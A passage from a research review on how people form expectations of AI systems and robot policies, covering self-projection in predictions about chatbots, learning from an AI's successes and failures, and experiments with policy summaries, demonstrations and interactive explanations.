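### Other people and experienced users

In September 2025, another 300 participants made the same choices and predicted the average choices of other people instead of the AI's. Self-projection was slightly stronger in predictions about people, with ρ for the AI averaging 0.87 times ρ for people and ranging from 0.63 to 1.24 times across problems. The predictions about people were also far more accurate. In the 100-token game, the average prediction was 24 and the true average was 20. Self-projection cancels out in a group's average, so it can't explain the larger error about the AI, which arose because the group expected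 the AI to choose much as people do.

People who used generative AI at least two days a week did not make more accurate predictions than lighter users, and neither did paying subscribers. Heavy users may have projected themselves slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a reduction in ρ of up to 0.16. These comparisons don't show how practising the task would affect people's predictions, because few users are likely to have seen a chatbot share money with strangers, and the experiment gave them no chance to learn from their mistakes.

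r depends on the model as well as on what people believe, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models from that period. In the 100-token game, r was 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini, which gave 31 tokens, and 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave 89. A newer model could therefore make people look well informed or badly misinformed without any change in their expectations. The estimate of ρ uses only people's own choices and their predictions, so it doesn't depend on what the AI chose, but it could change as people learn more about chatbots. Self-projection would become less of a mistake if chatbots adapted their choices to each user.

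### How a better-aligned AI can leave people worse off

Misjudging an AI matters most when people hand decisions to it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* studies this in a theoretical model where a user faces a decision without knowing its details. The user can pay to learn the details, make a default choice, or let the AI decide for free. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the user's ideal action.

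Suppose the default choice loses 100 on average, and learning the details would mean a larger loss. An AI that always misses the user's ideal by 22 loses 22² = 484, so the user should make the default choice. A user who notices only half of the AI's bias (r = 0.5) expects a loss of 11² = 121, which is still more than 100, so they do make the default choice. Suppose the developer then improves the AI so that it misses by only 18. Delegating would lose 324, which is much worse than the default, but the user expects a loss of 9² = 81. They therefore delegate and end up worse off than before the improvement. A user with r = 0.15 would delegate to any AI that missed by less than about 67, although delegating beats the default only if the AI misses by less than 10.

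Self-projection can have a similar effect on people with unusual tastes. Suppose ρ is 0.4, the AI always makes the ideal choice for the average person, and making the default choice means losing 100. Someone whose ideal is 16 away from the average expects to lose (0.6 × 16)² ≈ 92 by delegating, so they delegate and actually lose 256. Someone whose ideal is 17 away expects to lose 104 by delegating, so they make the default choice and lose 100.

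The model covers a single decision, so its users never see the results and reconsider. Real users do see how an AI performs, but they may draw the wrong conclusions from its successes and failures.

### Learning from an AI's successes and failures

A person who can't do easy sums is unlikely to be good at hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume the same of ChatGPT. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard.

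The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it, on average, an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people, who predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, gave that person about 85% on the easiest questions and 30% on the hardest. Participants assumed that questions harder for people would also be harder for ChatGPT, an error Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. It differs from self-projection, because participants expected ChatGPT to do much better than a person on hard questions. Everyone had to try each question before making a prediction, which may have drawn more attention to its difficulty than ordinary use would.

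This ranking also affects what people learn from a single answer. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A mistake is 20 times as likely to come from the weak student if the question is easy, but only twice as likely if it is hard. A right answer is good evidence of ability only if the question is hard.

Participants applied this reasoning to ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux showed them one of its answers and asked them to revise a prediction about another question. Their regression results imply that a right answer to a hard question raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a right answer to an easy one. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

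Some people kept making this kind of mistake even after a lot of feedback. In a second experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths question to a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The two versions also differed in wording, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

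Projection can also make people underrate an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They chose the mistakes in pairs that other parents had rated equally useless, but one mistake in each pair was more like one a person might make. For example, when someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more humanlike mistake than advice on baby food. Participants who saw the less humanlike mistakes lost more confidence in Dewey, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so a strange mistake was a poor guide to its overall quality.

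*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different one correctly, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the change could be badly mistaken. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing in which position after some football players had swapped places. Seeing this made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

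Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models. When wrong answers and missed opportunities counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The ranking is weak evidence for this because the scores are very close and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, with another program predicting what people would believe about each. All eight models are also now old. But the ranking isn't needed for the general argument that a more capable model can make more mistakes in use if its successes persuade people to rely on it for tasks it can't do.

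People may be better at generalising about each other than about language models. In a small comparison by Vafa and colleagues, participants' confidence tracked the accuracy of human answers more closely than the accuracy of language models' answers. But the comparison covered only chemistry questions and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from 15 people.

### Evidence against self-projection

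People sometimes rely less on their own performance when judging a machine than when judging another person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. On average, those who received no feedback estimated that the other person had scored 0.8 points higher than they had, and the AI 3.0 points higher. When they thought they had done badly, they expected the other person to have done badly too, but lowered their estimate for the AI much less.

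Kelly and colleagues also fitted statistical models to these estimates. A model that treated views of the AI as independent of views of oneself fitted slightly better than one that linked them among people who received feedback, while the linked model fitted slightly better among those who did not. Participants' views of their own ability therefore influenced their views of the AI less than their views of another person, but may still have had some effect.

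These results are compatible with the self-projection found in economic choices. People who don't know a trivia answer may well expect a computer to know it, so they can infer little about its score from their own. They have less reason to expect its answer to differ from theirs on a question of taste or a picture they recognise at once. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that people were especially likely to expect the classifier to be right about familiar images.

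### What people expect robots to give as reasons

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) tested whether how human a robot looks affects the explanations people expect from it. They showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm and looks like a machine; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Participants read about 10 household actions, such as recommending a nearby café, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

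Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, want, feel or choose. 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot were anthropomorphic, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The more human-like the robot, the less often participants expected it to cite an instruction from the user. They mentioned sensors and scanning most often for the Toyota robot.

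The percentages are high partly because the study defined anthropomorphism broadly. It counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because the sentence implies that the robot perceived the fridge, but someone could say the same of a simple machine with a sensor. Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. The study used one robot for each level of human-likeness, so other differences between the three robots may have affected the answers. Kopecka and Such ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and they describe the work as exploratory.

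Even a stronger result would provide little evidence about whether people can predict a robot's policy. For example, someone may expect the robot to explain that the fridge was empty but have no idea what it will buy.

### From chatbots to robots

None of the robot experiments described so far directly measures whether people project their own choices onto a robot. To do that, researchers would have to ask people what they would do in the robot's place and what they expect the robot to do. Kelly and colleagues cite work on humanoid robots by Sau-lai Lee and colleagues (2005) as evidence that people judge a machine's knowledge by their own, but a robot's knowledge doesn't determine which route it will take.

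Self-projection probably extends to robots in some form. Choosing between mud and a longer route is a trade-off on which people can reasonably disagree, like choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The result from the unplayed 200-token game suggests that someone who hates mud would expect the robot to avoid it on new maps as well as familiar ones. A person's initial beliefs about the robot would then cluster around their own reward weights, so Qian and Unhelkar's uniform prior would be a poor starting point for a teaching algorithm. The algorithm might do better by first asking people which way they would go.

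The size of the effect is much harder to apply to robots. The estimates of r describe how far particular chatbots differed from people on particular problems, so they can't be applied to a delivery robot. A robot's body also gives people clues that a chat window doesn't. People may see wheels and realize that the robot won't move as they do, though one navigation robot still confused its users by driving backwards. A human-like face may encourage people to project more, but Kopecka and Such's results can't show whether it does.

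Projection would also be harder to detect in predictions about routes. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to go round the mud may be projecting their own dislike of mud or may have miscounted the steps, and researchers can't tell which from the prediction alone.

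## Experiments with demonstrations chosen in advance

Researchers can test a rule for choosing demonstrations by showing one group of people a set picked by that rule and another group a set picked differently. Both groups then predict what the agent will do or judge how good it is. In the strictest version, participants can't ask questions or find out whether their answers were right, so a difference between the groups should come from the demonstrations. Unlike in ordinary teaching, a participant who misreads the first demonstration can't say so. The agents exist only in simulation, usually in a grid or a simple video game, where a few clips can cover far more of a policy than they could for a robot in a busy hospital.

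### Moments with the most at stake

Some rules use only the agent's own calculations and take no account of the viewer. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments at which a wrong move would cost the agent most. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in that state and then follows its policy. The maximum and minimum run over all the available actions. In their experiment, the algorithm ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept five important moments. It showed each one as a clip of 40 steps, so that viewers could see how the agent got into the situation and how it got out.

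One disastrous option can make a state important even if the agent has several equally good ones. Suppose a delivery robot expects the following rewards (the numbers are invented):

| | Left, ahead, right | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | −10, −10, −11 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Top of a staircase | −10, −10, −60 | 50 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gap between two trolleys | −40, −10, −40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

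HIGHLIGHTS would rank the staircase first. That clip would reassure a viewer that the robot doesn't drive down the stairs, but the robot has no reason to prefer going left to going ahead, so the viewer would learn nothing from its choice between them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead ranks situations by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which puts the trolleys first.

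None of these measures would select the runs used to teach the penalty for mud. On both of those maps, the robot's route was better than the alternative by only 1 point, and the runs were informative about its reward weights because the two routes were so close in value. Rules based on large differences in value are better for showing whether an agent copes with danger than for teaching how it makes close trade-offs.

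Amir and Amir tested their rule, HIGHLIGHTS, with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for different lengths of time, and participants used summaries of their play to choose which agent should play for them. The comparison summaries contained either random clips or the first clips from the agent's play. Participants chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and rated those summaries as more helpful.

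The most important moments in a game can look alike, so Amir and Amir tried a variant in which a new clip can replace only the most similar clip already in the summary. This improved people's choices further.

Choosing the better of two agents is easier than predicting what either will do. Someone may notice that one agent survives its encounters with ghosts and the other doesn't, without knowing which way either will turn. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly objects that such studies focused on how proficient an agent seemed, and argues for also showing people the agent's limitations.

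Relying on the agent's own values also means that the summary can omit dangers the agent hasn't learned about. If the delivery robot had never learned that stairs are dangerous, it would expect about −10 in every direction at the top of the staircase. The importance of that state would fall to almost zero, and the summary would leave out the situation that the owner most needs to see.

### Critical states and the decision to take control

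Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show prospective users the states that a policy treats as critical, so that they can check whether any they consider important are missing. A state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. For example, a self-driving car's critical states might include pedestrians on a crossing but not pedestrians elsewhere on the road. A user who noticed this could decline to ride in the car, or be ready to take control when someone steps out.

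To find out what people conclude from such displays, Huang and colleagues ran a study with 72 people using Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They constructed five sets of critical states by hand and showed each set to a different group. One set was correct, and each of the others had a flaw, such as a wrong move, a missing critical state or a harmless state presented as critical. A sixth group was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

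People trusted the policy much less after seeing it make a wrong move. A missing critical state did not significantly lower their trust ratings, and made them only slightly more inclined to take control. The researchers suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Belief projection would have the same effect. With about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the method depends on people noticing missing states, because the display shows a policy's blind spots only as gaps.

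The main study used two neural networks that steered a simulated car along a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar (one per 700 and one per 640 time steps), but the less-trained network failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people judged both networks. A third saw ten critical states from each, a third saw random states, and a third watched a minute of driving. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

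Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better network, but not significantly. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either network. The critical states therefore helped people tell the networks apart, but also made them more trusting of the worse one. The study can't show whether that extra trust was justified.

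Watkins and colleagues went on to study displays of this kind in *Explaining robot policies* (2021). They found that when an environment has many possible states, people understand a policy more quickly if they see critical ones. When the robot will work in conditions that differ from its training, however, exploratory states, which the robot would not visit by itself, are more effective. For example, a delivery robot trained only on dry pavements never encounters ice in training, so a summary of its ordinary runs can't show how it behaves on ice, whichever moments the algorithm selects. The right examples therefore depend on where people will use the robot as well as on its policy.

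### Teaching passengers how a car weighs risks

Other rules choose examples by predicting what the viewer will infer from them. In their 2017 work on communicating a car's reward function, Huang and colleagues tested their learner models on people. They recruited 191 people and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. Each group saw examples optimised for one learner model, either the exact learner or one of five looser ones. In each of six new traffic situations, participants then picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted against them if they were wrong.

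People scored highest when the examples were chosen for a learner who rules out a reward function only if its best path lies physically far from the observed one. They did significantly better than the group taught as exact learners, who saw a single example (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked the most successful of the five looser models before making this comparison, which makes a low p-value more likely by chance. Most of the other looser models did not do much better than the exact one. The number of examples does not seem to explain the differences, because it was almost unrelated to people's scores (r = 0.03).

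A follow-up group saw eight randomly chosen trips. People taught with the best learner model scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The researchers found a likely reason in the participants' mistakes. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, did worse on questions about merging behind than people who had seen no merges. They had apparently concluded that the car always merges ahead. Someone who sees the delivery robot avoid mud once, and never sees it drive through, could likewise conclude that it always avoids mud.

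Huang and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to add examples of any driving strategy it had left out. They tested this with two new groups (53 people after exclusions). Examples chosen with the learner model and full coverage now outperformed random trips (p = 0.049), while random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). They interpret this as evidence that the learner model contributes something beyond coverage. The evidence is weak, because the first result would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and finding one result significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two methods differ. The advice to show both sides of a trade-off is easier to accept, since it requires only a few extra examples.

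### Whether people imitate or infer rewards

Lage and colleagues tested whether examples work better when they match the way people extrapolate. Each of 147 participants did one of two tasks: predicting which drugs a policy would give in the HIV simulator, with the medical names disguised, or predicting an agent's moves on a grid of coloured tiles. Each person saw a summary designed either for an imitator or for someone who infers rewards, predicted nine new actions, and then described how they had decided.

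| | HIV simulator | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitating similar examples | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring rewards | one person | 27% |
| Correct predictions with the imitator's summary | 45% | 38% |
| Correct predictions with the reward learner's summary | 33% | 37% |
| Correct predictions by guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, most people imitated, and the summary designed for imitators helped them significantly more. They may have imitated because reasoning from rewards would have required working out how each drug changed six unfamiliar measurements. On the grid, by contrast, everyone knew what a move to the left would do.

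Which summary people saw made no significant difference on the grid. The researchers had picked summaries and test questions that should have produced a large difference, since simulated learners did several times better on those questions with the summary designed for them. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating, but even the reward reasoners did no better with the summary designed for them. How people reasoned therefore seems to have mattered more on the grid than which examples they saw. The comparison is only a correlation, though, and people who found the task easy may also have been better at explaining themselves.

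Some participants used features that neither learner model contained. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the tiles' colours.

### Surprising examples and the loss on easy questions

Lee and colleagues later reported that their 2021 method, which ordered demonstrations from least to most informative, did not produce significant learning gains. In 2022 they used it as the baseline for their counterfactual method, which picks demonstrations that should surprise the viewer. They also tested feature scaffolding, in which the first demonstrations reveal only some of the trade-offs. For example, a lesson might cover mud and steps before introducing the recharging station.

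The experiment had 216 participants, four of whom were excluded. Everyone did three tasks: the delivery robot, the skateboard, and a grid with two types of tile that carry a penalty. In each task, participants saw five or seven demonstrations, then predicted the robot's behavior in six new environments. The table gives the share of predictions that were optimal for the robot.

| Choice of demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
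|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Baseline with feature scaffolding | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Counterfactual with feature scaffolding | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Averaged across the feature scaffolding conditions, the counterfactual method raised scores on the hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered them on the easy tests from 90% to 83%. Each person took six easy and six hard tests, so each change amounts to less than half a test per person. The method had no significant effect on scores overall, and participants reported that it took more mental effort.

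Only the counterfactual group without feature scaffolding did worse on easy tests. Knowing the basic facts, such as that mud is bad, is usually enough to pass an easy test. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few counterfactual demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. A demonstration chosen to settle several trade-offs at once may well have left some viewers unsure of the basic facts, while people who saw the features introduced gradually had already learned them.

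On this reading, feature scaffolding was more useful than Lee and colleagues conclude. They say it had no effect because it made no significant difference averaged over the baseline and counterfactual groups. It made little difference to the baseline groups, whose lessons already began with the least informative runs. The counterfactual group with feature scaffolding had the highest overall score, but its lead was not statistically significant.

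An exact learner would have gained the same information from all four sets of demonstrations, because each set left the same area of possible reward weights. The differences in people's scores therefore suggest that the order of the demonstrations and the size of the steps between them matter. The learner model was better at predicting which tests people would find difficult. Lee and colleagues rated a test as hard if few of the reward weights a viewer might have in mind would lead to the right answer. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

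### Examples fitted to one person

A single set of demonstrations can't suit everyone if people start with different beliefs. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) developed personalised policy summarisation (*PPS*), which estimates each person's beliefs from a short quiz and then chooses examples for that person. The examples are therefore not strictly fixed in advance, but the viewer still can't ask questions and doesn't learn which quiz answers were right.

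The method builds on AI Teacher and allows for the possibility that a demonstration fails to get through. If p is the probability that the person understands an example e, the predicted belief in a candidate policy π is

b′(π) = p × P(π | e) + (1 − p) × b(π)

where P(π | e) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after e, and b(π) is the belief before it. In the mud example, an exact learner who starts undecided between costs of 1, 3 and 5 gives them probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 after the two-step detour. With p = 0.5, the method predicts 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42, so it may show another example that rules out a cost of 1. The value of p starts at 0.5 and then follows the share of quiz questions that the person gets right.

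Qian and colleagues first tested the quizzes online with 33 people. They told each person in words what the robot would do, intending to set that person's belief about its policy, and the algorithm then tried to infer the belief from 12 answers. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, it identified the right one for 12 people, compared with the one or two expected from guessing. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the right one for only two people, although for another 12 it picked a policy that agreed with the right one in 96% of states.

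Some of these failures may not be due to the algorithm. In the navigation task, only about half of people's answers were consistent with the description they had just read, so they may not have believed what the researchers assumed.

The main experiment involved 30 university students in two groups of 15. They all learned one policy from the same six examples and then heard that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Both groups saw three examples of the new policy, took two quizzes, and saw three more examples, so practice on the quizzes can't explain a difference between the groups. The algorithm used the quiz answers only for the personalised group.

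Students with personalised examples were better at identifying and ranking the robot's objectives. They averaged 86% in the navigation task, compared with 71% for the other group, and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 77%. They also scored higher on questions about what the robot or a human teammate should do in a given situation, but Qian and colleagues report a significant improvement only for the questions about objectives. The sample was too small to estimate the gain reliably.

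### Judging whether an update has helped

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if a software update has made a policy better or worse. The study included 280 people, after excluding 28. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system offered to replace the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers set the reward for each ball and the penalties for lava and extra steps, and told participants what these were.

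Three of the four groups watched the old and new policies side by side before deciding whether to accept the update. One group saw the policies on the board where its members had just given corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The fourth group saw no comparison, and the system accepted every update for them. In that group, updates improved performance on the board used for corrections 74% of the time, but improved average performance across 18 boards only 65% of the time.

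The board with the largest difference helped most when an update had made the policy worse across the 18 boards. People who saw it made the right choice in 72.7% of these cases, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. The second group may have done worse than chance because the updated policy often did look better on the original board, where they had made their corrections. The system had chosen each update to agree with those corrections. The original board was also the better guide to whether an update had helped on that board.

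Solomon and colleagues counted every round as a separate observation, although each person contributed several, so their p-values are probably too small. The difference of 31 percentage points is still large. A greater obstacle to using the method is that the system must know the user's reward function to find the board where the scores differ most. A robot that learns from corrections usually doesn't know that function, because it is still trying to learn the user's preferences.

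The groups who saw comparisons were about equally satisfied with them. People who saw the original board felt more strongly than the others that the display helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, even though they accepted most of the harmful updates.

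## Experiments in which people question the robot or are tested by it

Someone who misreads the first of several fixed demonstrations may go on to misread the rest. An interactive explanation can catch the mistake by letting people ask the robot about its behaviour, or by testing them and responding to their answers. Asking depends on people noticing that something puzzles them, while a test can expose a mistake they haven't noticed.

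### How a program answers questions about a policy

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a method that lets a robot answer three kinds of question: "when do you do X?", "what do you do when Y?" and "why didn't you do X?" The method describes each situation with predicates, which are true-or-false conditions that people can put into words.

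Suppose the delivery robot has three predicates: there is mud on the direct route, the detour adds more than two steps, and the robot is carrying a package. These can be true or false in eight combinations. The robot goes round a single patch of mud if the detour adds two steps and drives through it if the detour adds more, with or without a package.

To answer "when do you take the detour?", the program finds the combinations in which the policy takes it. There are two, which differ only in whether the robot has a package. The program then searches for the shortest logical expression that is true in those two and false in the other six. This expression omits the package because it makes no difference, and a sentence template turns the expression into "I take the detour when there is mud on the direct route and the detour adds no more than two steps".

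If the robot has just carried a package through mud and its owner asks why it didn't take the detour, the program compares that situation with the two in which the robot does take it. The shortest expression that distinguishes them is "the detour adds more than two steps". If the owner asks "what do you do when there is mud on the direct route?", the program lists every action the policy takes when that predicate is true. The answer is "I take the detour or drive through", which is correct but doesn't help anyone predict the robot's route.

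Answers like these can correct beliefs that a teaching algorithm has left out of its model. Someone who thinks the robot avoids mud only to protect its cargo could ask when it takes the detour, and the answer would not mention a package. But the answer is limited by the predicates. If the list left out the length of the detour, the program could not tell the muddy situations in which the robot takes the detour from those in which it doesn't. The version of the method in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) counts a combination of facts if the robot ever takes the action when those facts hold, so the answer would be "when there is mud on the direct route". Someone who would never drive through mud, and expects the same of the robot, would take this as confirmation.

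Hayes and Shah demonstrated their method on example cases. Boggess and colleagues tested answers of this kind with 116 people, using teams of simulated rescue robots. A drone can rescue a victim only with the help of a ground robot. When the question was "When does the drone rescue the victim?", a direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method produced an answer that listed irrelevant conditions about a fire and an obstacle and left out the need for help. A revised method considered only the robots and facts relevant to the question. People who read its answers got 5.2 of 6 questions about the robots right, compared with 2.3 for the direct adaptation.

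The score of 2.3 is about what people would get by guessing. In the published examples, two of the three types of question have yes-or-no answers and the third offers five actions, so guessing would score about 2.4 if all the questions followed this pattern. The study therefore shows that people can apply a relevant answer but get little from one that omits what they need.

A later version handles robots that act independently, so the order in which they finish their tasks is uncertain. Its answers distinguish what must happen first from what might need to happen first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour better with these answers than with those from an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, for all three kinds of question. In both studies, though, the researchers chose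 the questions, so the results don't show whether people would have asked them.

### Letting people choose the examples

The query tool ASQ-IT lets users ask their own questions and answers them with video. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe a version for a simulated car on a highway in *ASQ-IT*. The user picks from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should happen in between. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car moves from the top lane to the bottom one, watch them, and then ask for clips in which it stays behind another car throughout. The program translates each request into a temporal logic formula and searches a library of recorded driving for matching clips.

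Menus replaced free-form questions because, in pilot studies with the arcade game Frogger, people typed requests that were too ambiguous for the program to use, such as "The Frog can jump longer". The menus still allow 30,000 different queries about the car and nearly 11 billion about the frog.

Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies of ASQ-IT. One tested whether people with no background in AI could use the interface. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier paper on the tool, explains that these participants had to match queries to video clips and written descriptions. In the other, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary of its behaviour. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and used the clips to test them. However, like a fixed summary, ASQ-IT can only show what the agent did while the program was recording.

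In Qian and Unhelkar's AI Teacher, learners can set up a situation by moving the robot and adding or removing things such as a fire or a patient, then see which action the robot would take. Qian and Unhelkar gave 24 people 25 examples for each of three simulated robots. Each person learned about one robot from examples an algorithm chose, one from examples they requested, and one from a mixture of the two in proportions they chose.

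People made better predictions with the mixed strategy than with the algorithm's examples for every robot, especially the recycling robot (90% against 68%). Only eight people used each method on each robot. The published means and standard deviations imply that the recycling result would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.02), but not after a correction for comparing the methods on three robots. Across all three, the method had no significant effect on people's predictions or on their understanding of the robots' objectives.

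This comparison also changed how the algorithm's examples were chosen. People who saw only those examples got them from Huang and colleagues' greedy method, while the mixed group got theirs from AI Teacher's own planner. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from better examples rather than from asking questions.

Comparing the mixed strategy with requests alone avoids this problem, and their scores were about equal. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people know what they don't know better than the algorithm's model can predict. A simpler possible explanation is that requests could cover more varied situations. The algorithm's examples came in runs of five consecutive moves, so a budget of 25 covered only five stretches of behaviour, whereas a learner could request 25 unrelated situations. Randomly chosen situations might have worked just as well as the ones learners requested.

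Many participants quickly understood the recycling robot, which has about 80,000 states, but struggled with a navigation robot that has only 400, so difficulty did not depend on how many situations a robot could face. Qian and Unhelkar attribute the difference to behaviour that people did not expect, such as driving backwards. The navigation robot's goal was also arbitrary, since it headed for the nearest odd-numbered door and avoided even-numbered ones. Practice may have exaggerated the contrast, because everyone learned the recycling robot last. Still, the result matches belief projection, which predicts that people need far fewer examples to learn a policy that matches their own judgement than one that doesn't.

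Participants liked being able to make requests. In the final survey, 92% rated their own requests as important to their learning, and 63% said the same of the quizzes, even though they gave no feedback. Three quarters wanted both kinds of example and wanted to choose the proportions. One wrote that, without requests, someone could "run through the teacher's examples without paying attention".

### Testing the learner and responding to mistakes

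Lee and colleagues (2024) built their closed-loop system around tests. A lesson begins with demonstrations of a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud. The learner then draws the route they expect the robot to take on a map that looks different from the demonstration maps and has more clutter. If the route is wrong, the system shows it next to the right one, gives a simple demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests the learner again. After a second wrong answer, it gives only tests and corrections until the learner shows they have understood.

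The experiment compared three groups of 68 people on the delivery and skateboard tasks. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw corrections, but got no further help. The third had the full loop. In every group, the median number of demonstrations and tests combined was 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new environments per task.

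The table gives the mean regret of those predictions. Lee and colleagues published the bottom row and the first and last figures for the skateboard. The other figures are calculated from these and from the published average for each task, so rounding may have shifted them slightly.

| | Demonstrations only | With tests and corrections | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
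| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where demonstrations alone left much more room for improvement.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and excluded two, both from the full-loop group. One passed every test in the lessons and so never saw any remedial material. Excluding this person probably made the full loop look slightly worse. The other needed an exceptionally large number of attempts, so excluding them probably made the full loop look slightly better.

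The groups gave similar ratings for how well they understood the robot (p = .41) and how much each demonstration or test had helped. On the skateboard task, people who had tests without remedial help rated the teaching as less usable than people who had no tests (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect it is frustrating to learn you are wrong and then get no further instruction. A designer relying on these ratings might remove the tests, even though the people who took them made predictions that were, if anything, better.

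### Explaining one's reasoning and correcting someone else's mistakes

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong answer and ask them to explain and correct it. In several classroom studies, students taught this way did better on later tests. Narayan tried the method on robot policies, using the same two tasks and the version of Lee and colleagues' system that gives tests and corrections but no remedial examples.

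All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and were tested on the same maps. Fourteen only drew the route they expected. Another thirteen drew the route and explained their reasoning in writing. The remaining twelve saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, drew the right one and explained that too. Narayan took the wrong routes from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. Participants took a final test straight after the lessons, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later for another test.

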